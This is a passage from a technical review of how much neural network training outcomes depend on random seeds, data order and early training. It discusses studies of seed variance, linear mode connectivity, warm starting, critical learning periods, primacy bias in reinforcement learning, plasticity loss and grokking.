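The remaining spread is close to what independent errors would produce. Let εᵢ be the share of runs that misclassify image i. If an error on one image makes errors on other images neither more nor less likely, the variance of accuracy on n images is

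(1/n²) Σ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ).

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.149. From the small excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of similar images would have a standard deviation of only 0.033 points between seeds.

The networks still differ on individual images. One test image was classified correctly by 36.2% of the networks, so the result for that image depended on the seed. Jordan cites earlier work which found that two independently trained networks disagree about as often as each is wrong. At 94.42% accuracy, two runs would then differ on about 560 of the 10,000 images. Overall accuracy barely changes between runs because these disagreements cancel out.

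Jordan also found two settings in which the differences do not cancel. The first is when the test data differ from the training data. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the estimated standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary test images but 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. This agrees with McCoy and colleagues' finding that seeds matter more on data unlike the training data, though Jordan's effect is much smaller.

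The second is unstable fine-tuning. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. The estimated standard deviation was 0.21 points for BERT-Base and 2.08 points for the larger BERT-Large. The larger model may simply have been a poor match for the standard settings, since Jordan cites work suggesting that longer training at a lower learning rate, a gradual warm-up and a correction to the optimiser can reduce the instability. The difference therefore shouldn't be read as a general effect of size.

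### When the outcome becomes fixed

Training shuffles the data at random until the last step, but the shuffling may stop affecting the result much earlier. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained an image classifier for k steps, copied it, and finished training the two copies with different data orders and different random alterations to the images. They measured the error along the straight line between the finished copies' weights. If the error rose by less than 2 percentage points, they called the network stable from step k.

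| Network | Images | Share of training before the network was stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | None |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

For every network except LeNet, copies made at the very start ended up so far apart that the error between them rose to the level of random guessing. To check whether later copies agreed only because they had less time to diverge, Frankle and colleagues trained every copy for a full-length run, whatever the value of k. The results on CIFAR-10 did not change.

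The networks in the table differ in dataset as well as size, so the table does not show that larger networks take longer to become stable. On CIFAR-10, VGG-16 has about 50 times as many weights as ResNet-20 and became stable in half the time, but their architectures also differ. When stability was measured on the training images, ResNet-50 became stable later than the table shows, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any point tested.

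The result is now standard background. *Model Merging* (2026) describes it as showing that, after a certain point in training, the final network will lie in a fixed, linearly connected region. Networks in the same region can still behave differently, so the two copies may disagree on some inputs.

A barrier does not prove that two networks behave differently, either. Suppose a network has two hidden units and computes max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals x. The first unit has input weight 1 and output weight 1, and the second has −1 and −1. Swapping the units changes the weights but not the function. Yet halfway between the two versions every weight is zero, so the output is too. Researchers therefore need to test behaviour as well as geometry, as Juneja and colleagues did with HANS. Their models also shared a pretrained starting point, which makes this kind of swap less likely.

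Altıntaş, Kwok and colleagues (2025) found in *The Butterfly Effect* that extremely small changes to the weights during the first phase of training reliably make otherwise identical runs diverge, and that this sensitivity fades quickly. Summers and Dinneen (2021) had reported that changing a single bit in the starting weights produces as much disagreement between runs as changing the seed. Jordan reproduced this, though the result depended on the length of training.

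This sensitivity may explain why studies disagree about how much each source of randomness contributes to the variation between seeds. Jordan lists two studies that found initialisation more important than data order, and one that found the opposite. If any small difference can make two runs diverge, holding the data order fixed removes little of the variation as long as something else differs. A different shuffle may also have a large effect only because it introduces a small difference between the runs, and not because the order carries any useful information.

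### Does longer pretraining make fine-tuning more consistent?

Juneja and colleagues repeated their analysis with RoBERTa, which has the same architecture as BERT but was pretrained for longer. They found no clear clusters, and the models did better on HANS. In *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning*, a post he wrote in about two hours, Kirk conjectured from this contrast that fine-tuning becomes less path-dependent when pretraining has come closer to convergence, the point where further training no longer improves the model.

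He suggested that a briefly pretrained model has many combinations of features that fit the new task about equally well, so which one a run uses depends on chance. After longer pretraining, one set of features may be clearly the most predictive, so every run uses it. He also cited a study in which later pretraining checkpoints of a RoBERTa model were more likely to give linearly connected fine-tuned models, but he noted that each experiment used a single pair of models.

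The evidence from RoBERTa is not strong enough to support the conjecture. Juneja and colleagues reported that the barriers between RoBERTa models were about as high as those between BERT models, but the RoBERTa models did not divide into groups as the BERT models did. The fine-tuned RoBERTa models may have spread out continuously instead, in which case they could still depend on the seed as much as the BERT models. RoBERTa's training objective and settings also differed slightly from BERT's.

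Kirk predicted that fine-tuning should be more consistent for Chinchilla or LLaMA, which had many training tokens per weight, than for GPT-3 or PaLM, which had fewer. On this view, the amount of data per weight matters more than size, so a small model with a very long pretraining run could be more consistent than a much larger one. The small models that developers now train far beyond the compute-optimal ratio would be good for testing this.

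Even if the conjecture is right, consistent results from fine-tuning wouldn't show that the whole training process has low path-dependence. The fine-tuned copies all start from one pretrained model, and they may agree because pretraining fixed the features so firmly that fine-tuning could not change them. That would be strong persistence of early features. Kirk made a related point, warning that the shared outcome might not be good and that developers would be less able to change it.

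### Seeds and model size

Testing whether seed dependence falls with size requires training with several seeds at each of several sizes, which is expensive for language models. *PolyPythias* (Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) added 45 pretraining runs to five existing ones, giving ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. Training generally followed the same course across seeds and sizes, apart from a few outlier runs.

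Models that follow similar courses in training can still make different predictions. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compares models by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, Σ p log(p/q), where p and q are the probabilities that two models give to each possible next token. It is zero when the models agree exactly. The divergence between seeds fell sharply early in training, then rose sharply. After that it declined slowly in all but the smallest models, and the decline was faster in larger models.

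This is the most direct evidence that language models depend less on the seed as they grow. It also fits the theory of the feature-learning limit, where the random starting weights have no effect at infinite width. But a simpler explanation is that larger models may agree across seeds mainly because they have learned more of the text. Two models that both approach the true frequencies of the next token must also approach each other, whatever path each took. Consistent with this, Fehlauer and colleagues found that models trained from different seeds agreed sooner and more reliably on frequent tokens and on function words such as "the", for which the training data provides the most evidence.

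Jordan's work on image classifiers shows how strongly accuracy can affect the variation between seeds. Jordan proved that for two-class tasks, the variance of test accuracy between seeds is approximately the error rate divided by 2n, where n is the number of test examples. The proof assumes that real differences in quality between runs are negligible and that the runs are calibrated as a group, so that among images that 30% of runs call a cat, 30% are cats. The formula closely matched the results on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10. If a larger model makes a quarter as many errors, the standard deviation of its test accuracy across seeds halves, even if its remaining errors are just as arbitrary as before. A fair comparison between model sizes would therefore use inputs where the training data leaves the answer open, such as those in HANS.

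The Pythia models also all trained on about 300 billion tokens, regardless of size. This is closer to the fixed dataset in the theorems on wide networks than to compute-optimal training, so these results provide little evidence about what happens when data grows with the model. The largest model in *PolyPythias* is also nearly 4,000 times smaller than the largest DeepSeek model described above.

A larger model can depend more on its seed near the size at which an ability first appears. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities*, trained many small models and tested them on longer inputs than they had seen in training. At some sizes the distribution of results across seeds had two peaks, because some seeds learned the general rule and others did not. As size increased, the share of successful seeds changed gradually, even where a plot of one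 seed at each size would show a sudden jump.

Suppose that successful runs score 90%, failed runs score 10%, and a fraction p of runs succeed. The standard deviation across seeds is then 80√(p(1 − p)) points, which is 24 points when p is 0.1 or 0.9 and 40 points when p is 0.5. As p increases with model size, seed dependence for this ability would therefore rise and then fall, and a small study could find either trend depending on which sizes it included. Different abilities appear at different sizes, so a model could be past the peak for one and approaching it for another.

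*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) argues more broadly that as networks improve, they come to represent the world in the same way, even when their architectures and training data differ. It compares networks by which inputs each one places close together, and finds that stronger language models agree more with vision models. If networks converge even across different kinds of data, different seeds should hardly matter in the limit. However, the highest agreement it reports between vision and language is about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and it leaves open whether that counts as strong.

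*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) has since argued that common similarity scores rise with network width and depth even where there is no real agreement. After a correction for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained. Even networks that agree in this way could use their features differently. For example, two networks could both represent colour and shape, but one could rely on colour and the other on shape when the two conflict.

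### Comparison with random sampling

Another way to test whether the path matters is to remove it. Suppose that one draws weights at random until a network happens to fit the training data. The probability of ending with a particular function f that fits the data is

P(f | fit) = P(f) / P(fit),

where P(f) is the probability that random weights compute f, and P(fit) is the probability that they fit the data at all. Nothing in this formula refers to a training run. If gradient descent chose functions with the same probabilities, one could predict the likely results from the architecture and the distribution of starting weights alone, which is what Hebbar and Hubinger's claim H asks for.

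Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2021) argued in *Is SGD a Bayesian Sampler? Well, Almost* that the probabilities are roughly the same. SGD is stochastic gradient descent, the ordinary kind that uses random batches. Peleg and Hein (2024) objected in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* that the approximation behind this comparison requires infinitely wide networks, so they sampled the weights of finite networks directly. This limited them to tiny datasets, because a random labelling has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of matching even 16 two-class examples.

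In one experiment, researchers collected 2,000 networks that perfectly separated 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. An earlier study had found that SGD and random sampling generalise about equally well. The experiment gave the same result with that study's starting weights, as SGD reached 83.6% test accuracy and random sampling reached 82.8%. But those starting weights were so large that the gradient almost vanished as soon as the network fitted the data. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, while the sampled networks did not improve.

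The difference between SGD and random sampling grew with width. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but randomly sampled networks had about the same accuracy at every width, apart from a slight improvement in one case. The probability of drawing a network that fits the data did not change with width either. So the benefit of width in these experiments came from its effect on SGD. Adding layers made the sampled networks generalise worse, and the SGD-trained networks either got worse too or did not improve.

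SGD can have a preference that random sampling lacks without being path-dependent, because it could lead to the same kind of solution from every start. Another of Peleg and Hein's experiments suggests that it does. They took sampled networks that already fitted the data perfectly and trained them further with SGD. Almost all of them improved, and they ended with about the same accuracy as networks that started from ordinary random weights. The comparison between SGD and random sampling does count against the idea that one can predict training by measuring how much of the space of weights each solution occupies. It leaves open whether some other fixed measure would work, and no one can yet repeat the sampling on a large dataset.

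### Memory of the starting scale

The scale of the starting weights can matter much more than the particular random draw. In *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) multiplied the starting weights of residual networks by factors from 0.1 to 2.5 and trained them on CIFAR-10. They averaged test accuracy over ten seeds for each factor, and defined initialisation memory as the highest average minus the lowest.

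ResNet-9, a nine-layer network, fitted over 99.5% of its training images at every scale when trained with plain SGD, a low learning rate of 0.001 and batches of 128 images. But its test accuracy ranged from about 85% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest, a spread of 26.5 points. Extending training from 300 epochs to 5,000 barely changed the spread.

| Training method for ResNet-9, batches of 128 | Spread in test accuracy |
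|---|---|
| SGD, learning rate 0.001 | 26.5 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01 | 23.8 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.1 | 8.1 points |
| AdamW, learning rate 0.001 | 4.7 points |
| Adam, learning rate 0.001 | 4.3 points |
| Muon, learning rate 0.001 | 4.0 points |
| SGD, learning rate 0.01, with a penalty on large weights | 0.3 points |
| SGD with well-tuned standard settings | 0.0 points |

Adam is the basis of AdamW, and Muon is a newer optimiser that also rescales its steps. The last row combines a learning rate of 0.1 with momentum, a weight penalty and random alterations to the images, and it reached 94.2% accuracy at every starting scale. So the starting scale does not always affect the result of plain SGD, but it does when the settings do little to move the weights away from that scale.

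Das and colleagues explain this with measures of accumulated regularisation. For the noise and finite step size of SGD, the measure is (1/b) Σ η², where b is the batch size, η is the learning rate and the sum runs over all the steps. For a weight penalty of strength λ, it is λ Σ η. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 increases the first measure about 17-fold, whereas raising the learning rate tenfold increases it 100-fold over the same number of steps. Larger batches slow its growth, both through the factor 1/b and because each epoch contains fewer steps. The effect of the learning rate fits the results at a batch size of 16, where raising it from 0.001 to 0.01 cut the spread from 22.8 to 9.7 points.

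This is consistent with the solvable models, in which gradient flow preserves an early imbalance and large steps can undo it. Noise and weight penalties also break this conservation law. A network can therefore fit its training data long before the effects of its starting weights disappear.

Each figure compares averages over seeds, so these spreads do not measure seed dependence. They show how much deliberately changing the starting scale can matter, even when runs at any one scale may look consistent. Developers rarely vary the scale so widely, and they mostly train language models with AdamW, so lasting effects of the starting scale are probably not a large source of variation in practice. That conclusion does not extend to features learned from data, because erasing the effect of the weights' initial size is a much weaker requirement than erasing what the network learned from the first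 billion tokens.

### Batch noise in a single pass

In the image experiments above, the networks saw the same training examples many times. Developers of language models often use most of their data only once, and random batches seem to play a different role in that case. In *Beyond Implicit Bias*, Vyas, Morwani and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers and the smallest GPT-2 language model to compare small batches, whose gradients are noisy, with large ones.

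When training repeated the data, small batches often led to a better final loss, so noise changed where training ended. This advantage disappeared in a single pass over the data, where larger batches gave a lower loss throughout for the same number of steps. This comparison does not account for the extra computation that each step with a larger batch takes.

The higher loss of the noisy runs could mean that noise sends training towards a different and worse solution, or that it only perturbs a network that is following nearly the same course. To distinguish these explanations, Vyas and colleagues started runs with small batches and later switched them to large ones. Soon after the switch, the loss dropped to the curve of a run that had used large batches from the beginning, although in the language model the curves matched only after a shift in time.

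They then compared the predictions themselves, using the total variation distance, ½ Σ |p − q|, between two networks' output probabilities. After the switch, a formerly noisy network differed from a large-batch network about as much as two large-batch networks with different seeds differed from each other, so by this measure the noisy phase had no additional lasting effect.

The baseline in that comparison is the nonzero distance between two seeds. The experiment therefore shows that batch noise adds little to the differences that random starting weights already cause, but not that single-pass training gives the same function every time. An average distance over ordinary test examples could also miss a difference like the one McCoy and colleagues found on rare sentence types. Vyas and colleagues call their conclusion a hypothesis about natural tasks and cite a toy problem in which it fails.

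### What random shuffling leaves untested

Even if 100 runs with different seeds all give the same result, the chance of a different result on any given run could still be about 3%, since 0.97¹⁰⁰ is roughly 0.05. Juneja and colleagues found only one outlier among 48 grammar models, and a smaller set of runs could easily have missed it.

A second problem is that random shuffles are nearly all alike, which more runs cannot fix. Suppose that half of a large dataset comes from source A and half from source B. In the first 10,000 examples of a random shuffle, the share from A has a standard deviation of only half a percentage point, so almost every seed begins with between 48.5% and 51.5% of its examples from A. A shuffle that puts all of A first is possible in principle, but no feasible number of runs would produce it.

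Agreement between seeds is therefore evidence that small variations around an even mixture do no lasting harm, but it cannot show that data order is harmless, because the runs never include an order that differs much from the others. Researchers have to deliberately put one kind of data first to find out what effect that has.

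## Experiments that change the first phase of training

To test whether early training has a lasting effect, researchers can give two networks different data at the start and the same data afterwards. If the networks still differ at the end, the later phase has not removed the effect of the first. The longer the later phase, the more convincing this result is.

### Blurred images

Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 and blurred the images for the first part of training by shrinking each one from 32 by 32 pixels to 8 by 8 and enlarging it again. The network then trained on sharp images for 160 epochs. A control network trained only on sharp images, also for 160 epochs.

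If the images stayed blurred beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network ended up with much more error than the control, up to three times as much. To find out when the network was most vulnerable, Achille and colleagues blurred the images for 40 epochs at a time, starting at different points. The network was most sensitive around epoch 30, while accuracy was still rising quickly, and late blurring had little or no effect. Kleinman and colleagues later found the same pattern in deep linear networks.

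The critical period also appeared with a constant learning rate, although it lasted longer, so the falling learning rate in the main experiment can't fully explain it. That rate fell by 3% every epoch and would have been at about 5% of its starting value after 100 epochs of blur, leaving the network less able to change. The critical period also appeared in a residual network, in a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits, and with Adam in place of SGD, and the impairment was greater in deeper networks.

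Other early disturbances did much less harm. Networks that first saw the images upside down, or with the labels systematically swapped, soon recovered. Random noise in place of the images did some lasting damage, but less than blur did. This suggests that the harm from blur comes from what the network learns during the blurred phase, not just from the time without sharp images. The network learns to classify without fine detail when it trains on blurred photographs, whereas it learns nothing about photographs from noise. Upside-down photographs still contain fine detail, so features learned from them remain useful.

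Achille and colleagues looked for the cause in the Fisher information, which measures how strongly the network's output probabilities depend on its weights. They tracked its total,

tr(F) = E‖∇ log p(y|x)‖²,

where p(y|x) is the probability the network gives to label y for image x, the gradient is with respect to the weights, and y is drawn from the network's own predictions. This also approximates the curvature of the loss. In normal training it rose quickly and then fell while accuracy continued to improve, and sensitivity to blur rose and fell with it.

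In a normally trained network, the middle layers held most of this information. After 100 epochs of training on blurred images, the last layers held more of it, and the middle layers stayed underdeveloped even after the images were sharpened. If the blur ended sooner, the network could partly reorganise. Achille and colleagues suggest that training passes through a narrow, highly curved region of the loss while the network forms features, then enters a flat valley that it can't easily leave. Their evidence is correlational, since they didn't change the curvature separately from the data.

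### Starting with half the data

Early training can do harm even when the early data is ordinary. In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) trained networks to convergence on a random half of the training images and then on all of them. Developers might use this method, called warm starting, to update a model when new data arrives. The control networks started from random weights and trained on all the images from the beginning.

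| Dataset and model, trained with Adam | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, residual network | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-10, three-layer network | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression | 33.8% | 33.3% |
| CIFAR-100, residual network | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| House numbers, residual network | 93.6% | 93.5% |

The percentages are accuracies on held-out images. On CIFAR-10, the residual networks fitted their training images equally well with either start, so their fit to the training data would not have revealed the damage. Logistic regression was not significantly affected, as the theory predicts for a convex loss.

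Even a few epochs on the first half of the data reduced the final accuracy. When Ash and Adams supplied the images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each addition, the gap between warm and fresh starts widened as the data accumulated.

These networks were far less accurate than a well-tuned CIFAR-10 classifier, partly because Ash and Adams did not randomly alter the images or vary the learning rate during training. But better training methods do not seem to remove the effect. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* (2024), warm-started networks still generalised worse than fresh ones when the training images were randomly altered.

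Ash and Adams also tried many combinations of learning rate and batch size. Some warm-started networks matched the fresh ones but took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with the weights from the first phase. These settings apparently worked by erasing the effects of early training.

A quicker remedy was to shrink every weight and add a little noise before the second phase:

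θ ← λθ + noise, with λ between 0 and 1.

With λ = 0.6, networks that received images in batches of 1,000 were as accurate as freshly initialized networks and trained much faster. Ash and Adams attribute this to the balance of gradients. By the end of the first phase, the network has almost no error on the old images, so the new images dominate the gradient.

Shrinking the weights corrects this. For example, in a three-layer network with no bias terms and units that compute max(0, x), multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the output by 0.6³, or 0.216. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, an output of 5 on an old image becomes 1.08. A new image with an output of 0 contributed about 75 times as much to the gradient as the old image before the shrinking, and contributes about twice as much after it. The predicted labels don't change.

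Unbalanced gradients are probably not the whole cause. Shrinking only the last layer also makes the network less confident on old images, but it did not close the gap, and neither did penalizing confident predictions. Penalizing large weights throughout training helped warm and fresh networks alike but left a gap between them, so large weights alone are an unlikely explanation too.

### Early experience in reinforcement learning

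In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from the rewards that follow its actions. Many agents store their experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. In *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022) found that such agents can rely too heavily on their earliest experience and then fail to learn from what comes later.

Their most extreme test used a simulated four-legged robot that had to learn to run. After the first 100 data points, they updated the agent 100,000 times on those points alone, then returned to the normal rate of one update per step. The agent had not recovered after almost a million further steps. The control was an identical agent without the extra updates.

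Nikishin and colleagues tested whether poor data caused the failure, since an agent that runs badly collects experience of running badly. They took an agent that had failed to learn when updated nine times per step and gave its stored experience to a new agent with random weights. The new agent quickly approached the best possible performance, so the data was good enough to learn from and the problem was in the first agent's weights. The feedback between actions and data may still make an early accident worse.

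The remedy was to reset some or all of the layers to random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer.

| Algorithm and tasks | Layers reset | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPR, 26 Atari games | Last of 5 | 0.380 | 0.478 |
| SAC, simulated control | All | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ, simulated control from images | Last 3 of 7 | 569 | 762 |

The scores are averages over the middle half of the results, which limits the influence of unusual runs. The 95% intervals for SAC overlap, so its average gain is less certain than the others. Resets helped more when the agent made more updates per step, and at 32 updates per step they more than doubled SAC's score. They brought no major benefit on a task that the agent already learned reliably without resets.

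Nikishin and colleagues also varied the details of the reset. Clearing the optimiser's running averages made almost no difference, so they were not the source of the problem. Resets worked even when the new weights came from the same random seed as the original ones, so an unlucky starting point was not the cause either. Emptying the replay buffer at each reset was very harmful because the agent lost the data it needed to relearn the task.

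### Why networks stop learning

Loss of plasticity is a network's declining ability to learn new material after earlier training. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers first attributed it to overfitting to the first data, or to the reuse of poor features learned from that data. They have since focused on measurable changes inside the network, mainly inactive units, growing weights and less varied features.

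A unit that computes max(0, x) becomes "dead" if its input is negative for every example. Its output and gradient are then always zero, so training on those examples can't revive it directly. Growing weights cause a different problem in the many networks with normalisation layers that cancel the overall scale of the weights before them. If those weights double, the output stays the same but the gradient halves, so a step of plain gradient descent at the same learning rate changes the weights by only a quarter as much relative to their size.

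Loss of variety means that many units respond to inputs in nearly the same way. Researchers measure this with the effective rank of a layer, roughly the number of independent patterns in its activity. A layer with 100 units that all rise and fall together has an effective rank of 1.

*Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023) trained networks on long sequences of tasks. As the networks lost the ability to learn, the share of dead units rose, their weights grew larger on average and their effective rank fell. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) found a similar pattern in four types of network, including a vision transformer. Across 40 small image-classification tasks, dead or duplicate units became more common as accuracy on the training images fell.

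These changes occur together, so it is hard to tell which of them is responsible. Counts of dead units can also be misleading. In one experiment in *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2025), the count fell during training as the number of image classes grew from 5 to 100. A wider range of images is more likely to activate any given unit, so the study compared the count with that of a network reset during training.

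The success of resets does not show whether dead units, large weights or duplicated features caused the problem, because replacing a layer with random weights removes all three at once. Shrinking is more selective. In a network without bias terms, multiplying every weight by the same positive number leaves dead units dead and the effective rank unchanged, so any benefit must come from something else. The added noise could revive dead units or separate duplicates, and Ash and Adams found that it often improved accuracy.

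The term "loss of plasticity" also covers two different failures. In the long task sequences, networks became unable to fit even their training data. Warm-started networks usually fit their training data perfectly and do worse only on new images, as *Slow and Steady Wins the Race* confirmed for modern architectures. Dead units might explain the first failure, but they don't directly explain poor generalisation in networks that fit their data.

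### Learning order and internal representation

Early training can also change a network's internal features without visibly affecting its behaviour. In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer networks to report two properties of a list of 32 binary inputs. The easy property was the value of one input, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other inputs was odd. Each property had its own output, so the network had to learn both.

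They then measured how much of the variation in the last hidden layer each property explained. In ordinary training, the network learned the easy property first, and that property explained far more of the variation than the hard one, even though the network computed both perfectly on new inputs. The easy property's share kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

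To separate the effect of order from that of difficulty, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard property until they had learned it before adding the easy one. This narrowed the gap, but the easy property still dominated. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), likewise concludes that learning order explains only part of the difference.

Part of the remaining gap arose because the first measure missed the various intermediate results a network can use to compute a hard property. When Lampinen and colleagues counted all the variation related to the four relevant inputs, the gap vanished in networks that had learned the hard property first but remained large in those that had learned both properties together. By this broader measure, networks with the same behaviour differed substantially depending on the order in which they had learned the properties.

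This matters for researchers who inspect models by looking at the strongest patterns in their activity. In one of the ordinarily trained networks, the two strongest patterns revealed almost nothing about the hard property. But the network still used a weak signal for it, because when Lampinen and colleagues altered the activity along that signal's direction, the network changed its answer about the hard property and not about the easy one.

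Making the networks wider had little effect on the gap between easy and hard properties, but making them deeper increased it. The width comparison covers only the overall gap, so it does not show whether the part due to learning order changes with width.

### Grokking

Grokking is the clearest case of a network replacing what it learned first. Power and others reported it in 2022 in small networks trained on tasks such as adding two numbers and taking the remainder after division by 97. The network first memorises the training examples and fails on all others. After much more training, its accuracy on new examples suddenly rises. In 2023, Nanda and others found that a network trained on such a task builds a general method based on periodic waves.

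The two-pathway model from earlier can show why an early solution might give way. Suppose that one pathway memorises and the other uses the general rule, and that the general pathway produces twice as much output from weights of the same size. If a penalty shrinks every weight at a rate λ, then

- the squared weights of the memorising pathway grow at the relative rate 2(e − λ);
- those of the general pathway grow at the relative rate 2(2e − λ),

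where e is the remaining error. If the memorising pathway has a large head start, it fits the data first and stops growing when e = λ. At that error the general pathway still grows at the relative rate 2λ, so it eventually takes over. The error then falls to λ/2, and the memorising pathway shrinks away. Without the penalty, e falls to zero and the head start is permanent.

In this model the delay is proportional to 1/λ. If the general pathway's squared weights start at 0.0001, they take about 390 units of time to reach 0.25 when λ is 0.01, and about 3,900 when it is 0.001. Real networks show a similar trend. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained small transformers to add numbers modulo 97 with ordinary shuffling. They took an average of 253 epochs to learn the general rule with a weight penalty of 0.1, and 1,776 with a penalty of 0.01.

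LeDoux cites 2024 work in which the penalty moves networks from the lazy regime into feature learning. If that is right, feature learning ends the influence of the early, memorised solution. This complicates the counter-argument about size, because feature learning can erase early solutions as well as preserve them.

### A claim that data order explains the delay

LeDoux's main experiment tested whether the order of the examples causes the delay in grokking. The task was addition modulo 9,973, with 300,000 training examples, about 0.3% of all possible pairs. Four two-layer transformers started from the same weights and trained on the same examples for up to 5,000 epochs, and only the order differed.

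| Order of the examples | Accuracy on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Sorted by the first number's remainder after division by 99, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 487 |
| One random order, repeated every epoch | 99.5% by epoch 659 |
| A new random order every epoch | 0.30% after 5,000 epochs |
| Sorted by the correct answer, repeated every epoch | 0.01% after 5,000 epochs |

LeDoux traces the effect to a term in the formula for swapping two gradient steps. The term largely cancels under fresh shuffling but can accumulate if the order repeats. This can help or harm training, and the last order in the table prevented the network from learning at all.

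The internal waves are the best evidence that the network picked up information from the order of the examples. With the first order, the strongest wave had a frequency of 101, which is 9,973 divided by 99, rounded to the nearest whole number. No single example contains the number 99, which LeDoux used only to sort the examples. This frequency was the strongest by epoch 3, and it emerged with all six seeds LeDoux tried, although one of those networks never exceeded about 25% accuracy.

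LeDoux concludes that order entirely explains the delay in this experiment, which is probably too strong. In the sorted run, accuracy reached 90% on the training examples by about epoch 140 but stayed below 5% on new ones until about epoch 200. So a shorter delay remained, even if the network was already building the general solution. The ordinary shuffled run, the essential comparison, used only one seed. It never learned the rule, so the experiment can't show how long its delay would have been.

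The effect was much smaller when the networks trained on a larger share of the possible pairs. In the modulo-97 experiments, they trained on 26.5% of the pairs and always learned the general rule with ordinary shuffling. Repeating a fixed order cut the training time by about 9% with the strongest weight penalty and by up to 32% with the weakest.

This is also a single-author study of one kind of task. The task is unusually favourable because, as LeDoux points out, almost any fixed order of the numbers contains some periodic pattern that is useful for modular addition, which may not be true of other tasks. LeDoux also notes that grokking occurs when every step uses the whole dataset, which leaves no order to vary, and in some models that don't use gradient descent. Order therefore can't explain every case of grokking.

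The experiment shows strong order dependence, but it doesn't show that the first few epochs had a lasting effect, because the order that favoured a frequency of 101 at epoch 3 continued to favour it in every later epoch. A test of persistence would have to use the sorted order briefly, then switch to ordinary shuffling and check whether the network kept that frequency and still learned the rule.

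### Lasting harm and delay

A network that seems permanently damaged may only need more time. Achille and colleagues describe the damage from blur as permanent, but their main experiment allowed 160 epochs for recovery. Memorisation in the modulo-97 networks would also have looked permanent after 160 epochs, since even the fastest of them took 230 epochs on average to learn the general rule.

As with the starting scale of the weights, training longer helps only if something keeps moving them. A warm-started network that fits all its training images has almost no gradient left, so under the same settings its disadvantage will probably last. With a higher learning rate or smaller batches, the same early training might cause only a delay. A useful test would therefore continue training until the gap between the two networks stops shrinking, and repeat this at several learning rates and strengths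 of weight penalty.

Most of the networks in these experiments are also small and train on the same data many times. LeDoux's network saw each example 487 times before it reached 99.5% accuracy, and the agent with the worst early training made 100,000 updates on 100 data points. A language model trained in a single pass over its text rarely gets close to zero error on its early data, so the imbalance Ash and Adams measured between old and new gradients may be much weaker. But a single pass also gives the model fewer chances to replace a poor early solution, which took the modulo-97 networks hundreds of passes.

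## Experiments that vary model size and training history together

Most experiments on early training use networks of a single size, so they can show that history matters but not whether it matters less in larger networks. To test this directly, researchers can train networks of several sizes with the same pair of histories and measure how much difference the histories make at each size. Harwani and Zheng did this in October 2026 for both image classifiers and language models.

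### Random labels first

They compare two runs at each size. One trains on the target data from the start, and the other trains on different data first. Both then go through the same second phase, which consists mostly of target data. Primacy sensitivity is the gap in target loss that remains between them:

Δ(N) = lim [ℓ(θ_other(t)) − ℓ(θ_target(t))] as t → ∞,

where N is the number of weights, θ(t) is the network after t steps, and ℓ is its loss on the target data. The limit is there to separate lasting harm from delay. In practice, Harwani and Zheng continued the second phase until target performance levelled off.

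The image experiments used networks with two hidden layers and three sets of small images (digits, clothing and Japanese characters). The first phase lasted 30,000 updates and used ordinary images with fixed random labels, which a network can only memorise. The second phase lasted 120,000 updates, and every fourth update used a new set of random labels. Real and random labels had separate output layers, so any interference had to come from the shared hidden layers.

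Narrow networks that began training on random labels ended with much higher error than those that began with the real task. This gap shrank sharply as width increased and almost disappeared in the widest networks. Narrow networks learned the real task well when they started with it, so a lack of capacity can't explain the gap.

Harwani and Zheng tested the idea that wide networks use spare units for the real task. They listed the most active units in each layer at the end of each phase and measured the overlap of the two lists, defined as the number of units on both divided by the number on either. If each list were a random tenth of the units, the overlap would be about 0.05 at any width, so widening a network does not automatically lower it. The measured overlap generally fell with width, along with the gap in error. With the strictest definition of "most active", the overlap became less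 reliable and rose again in the larger networks.

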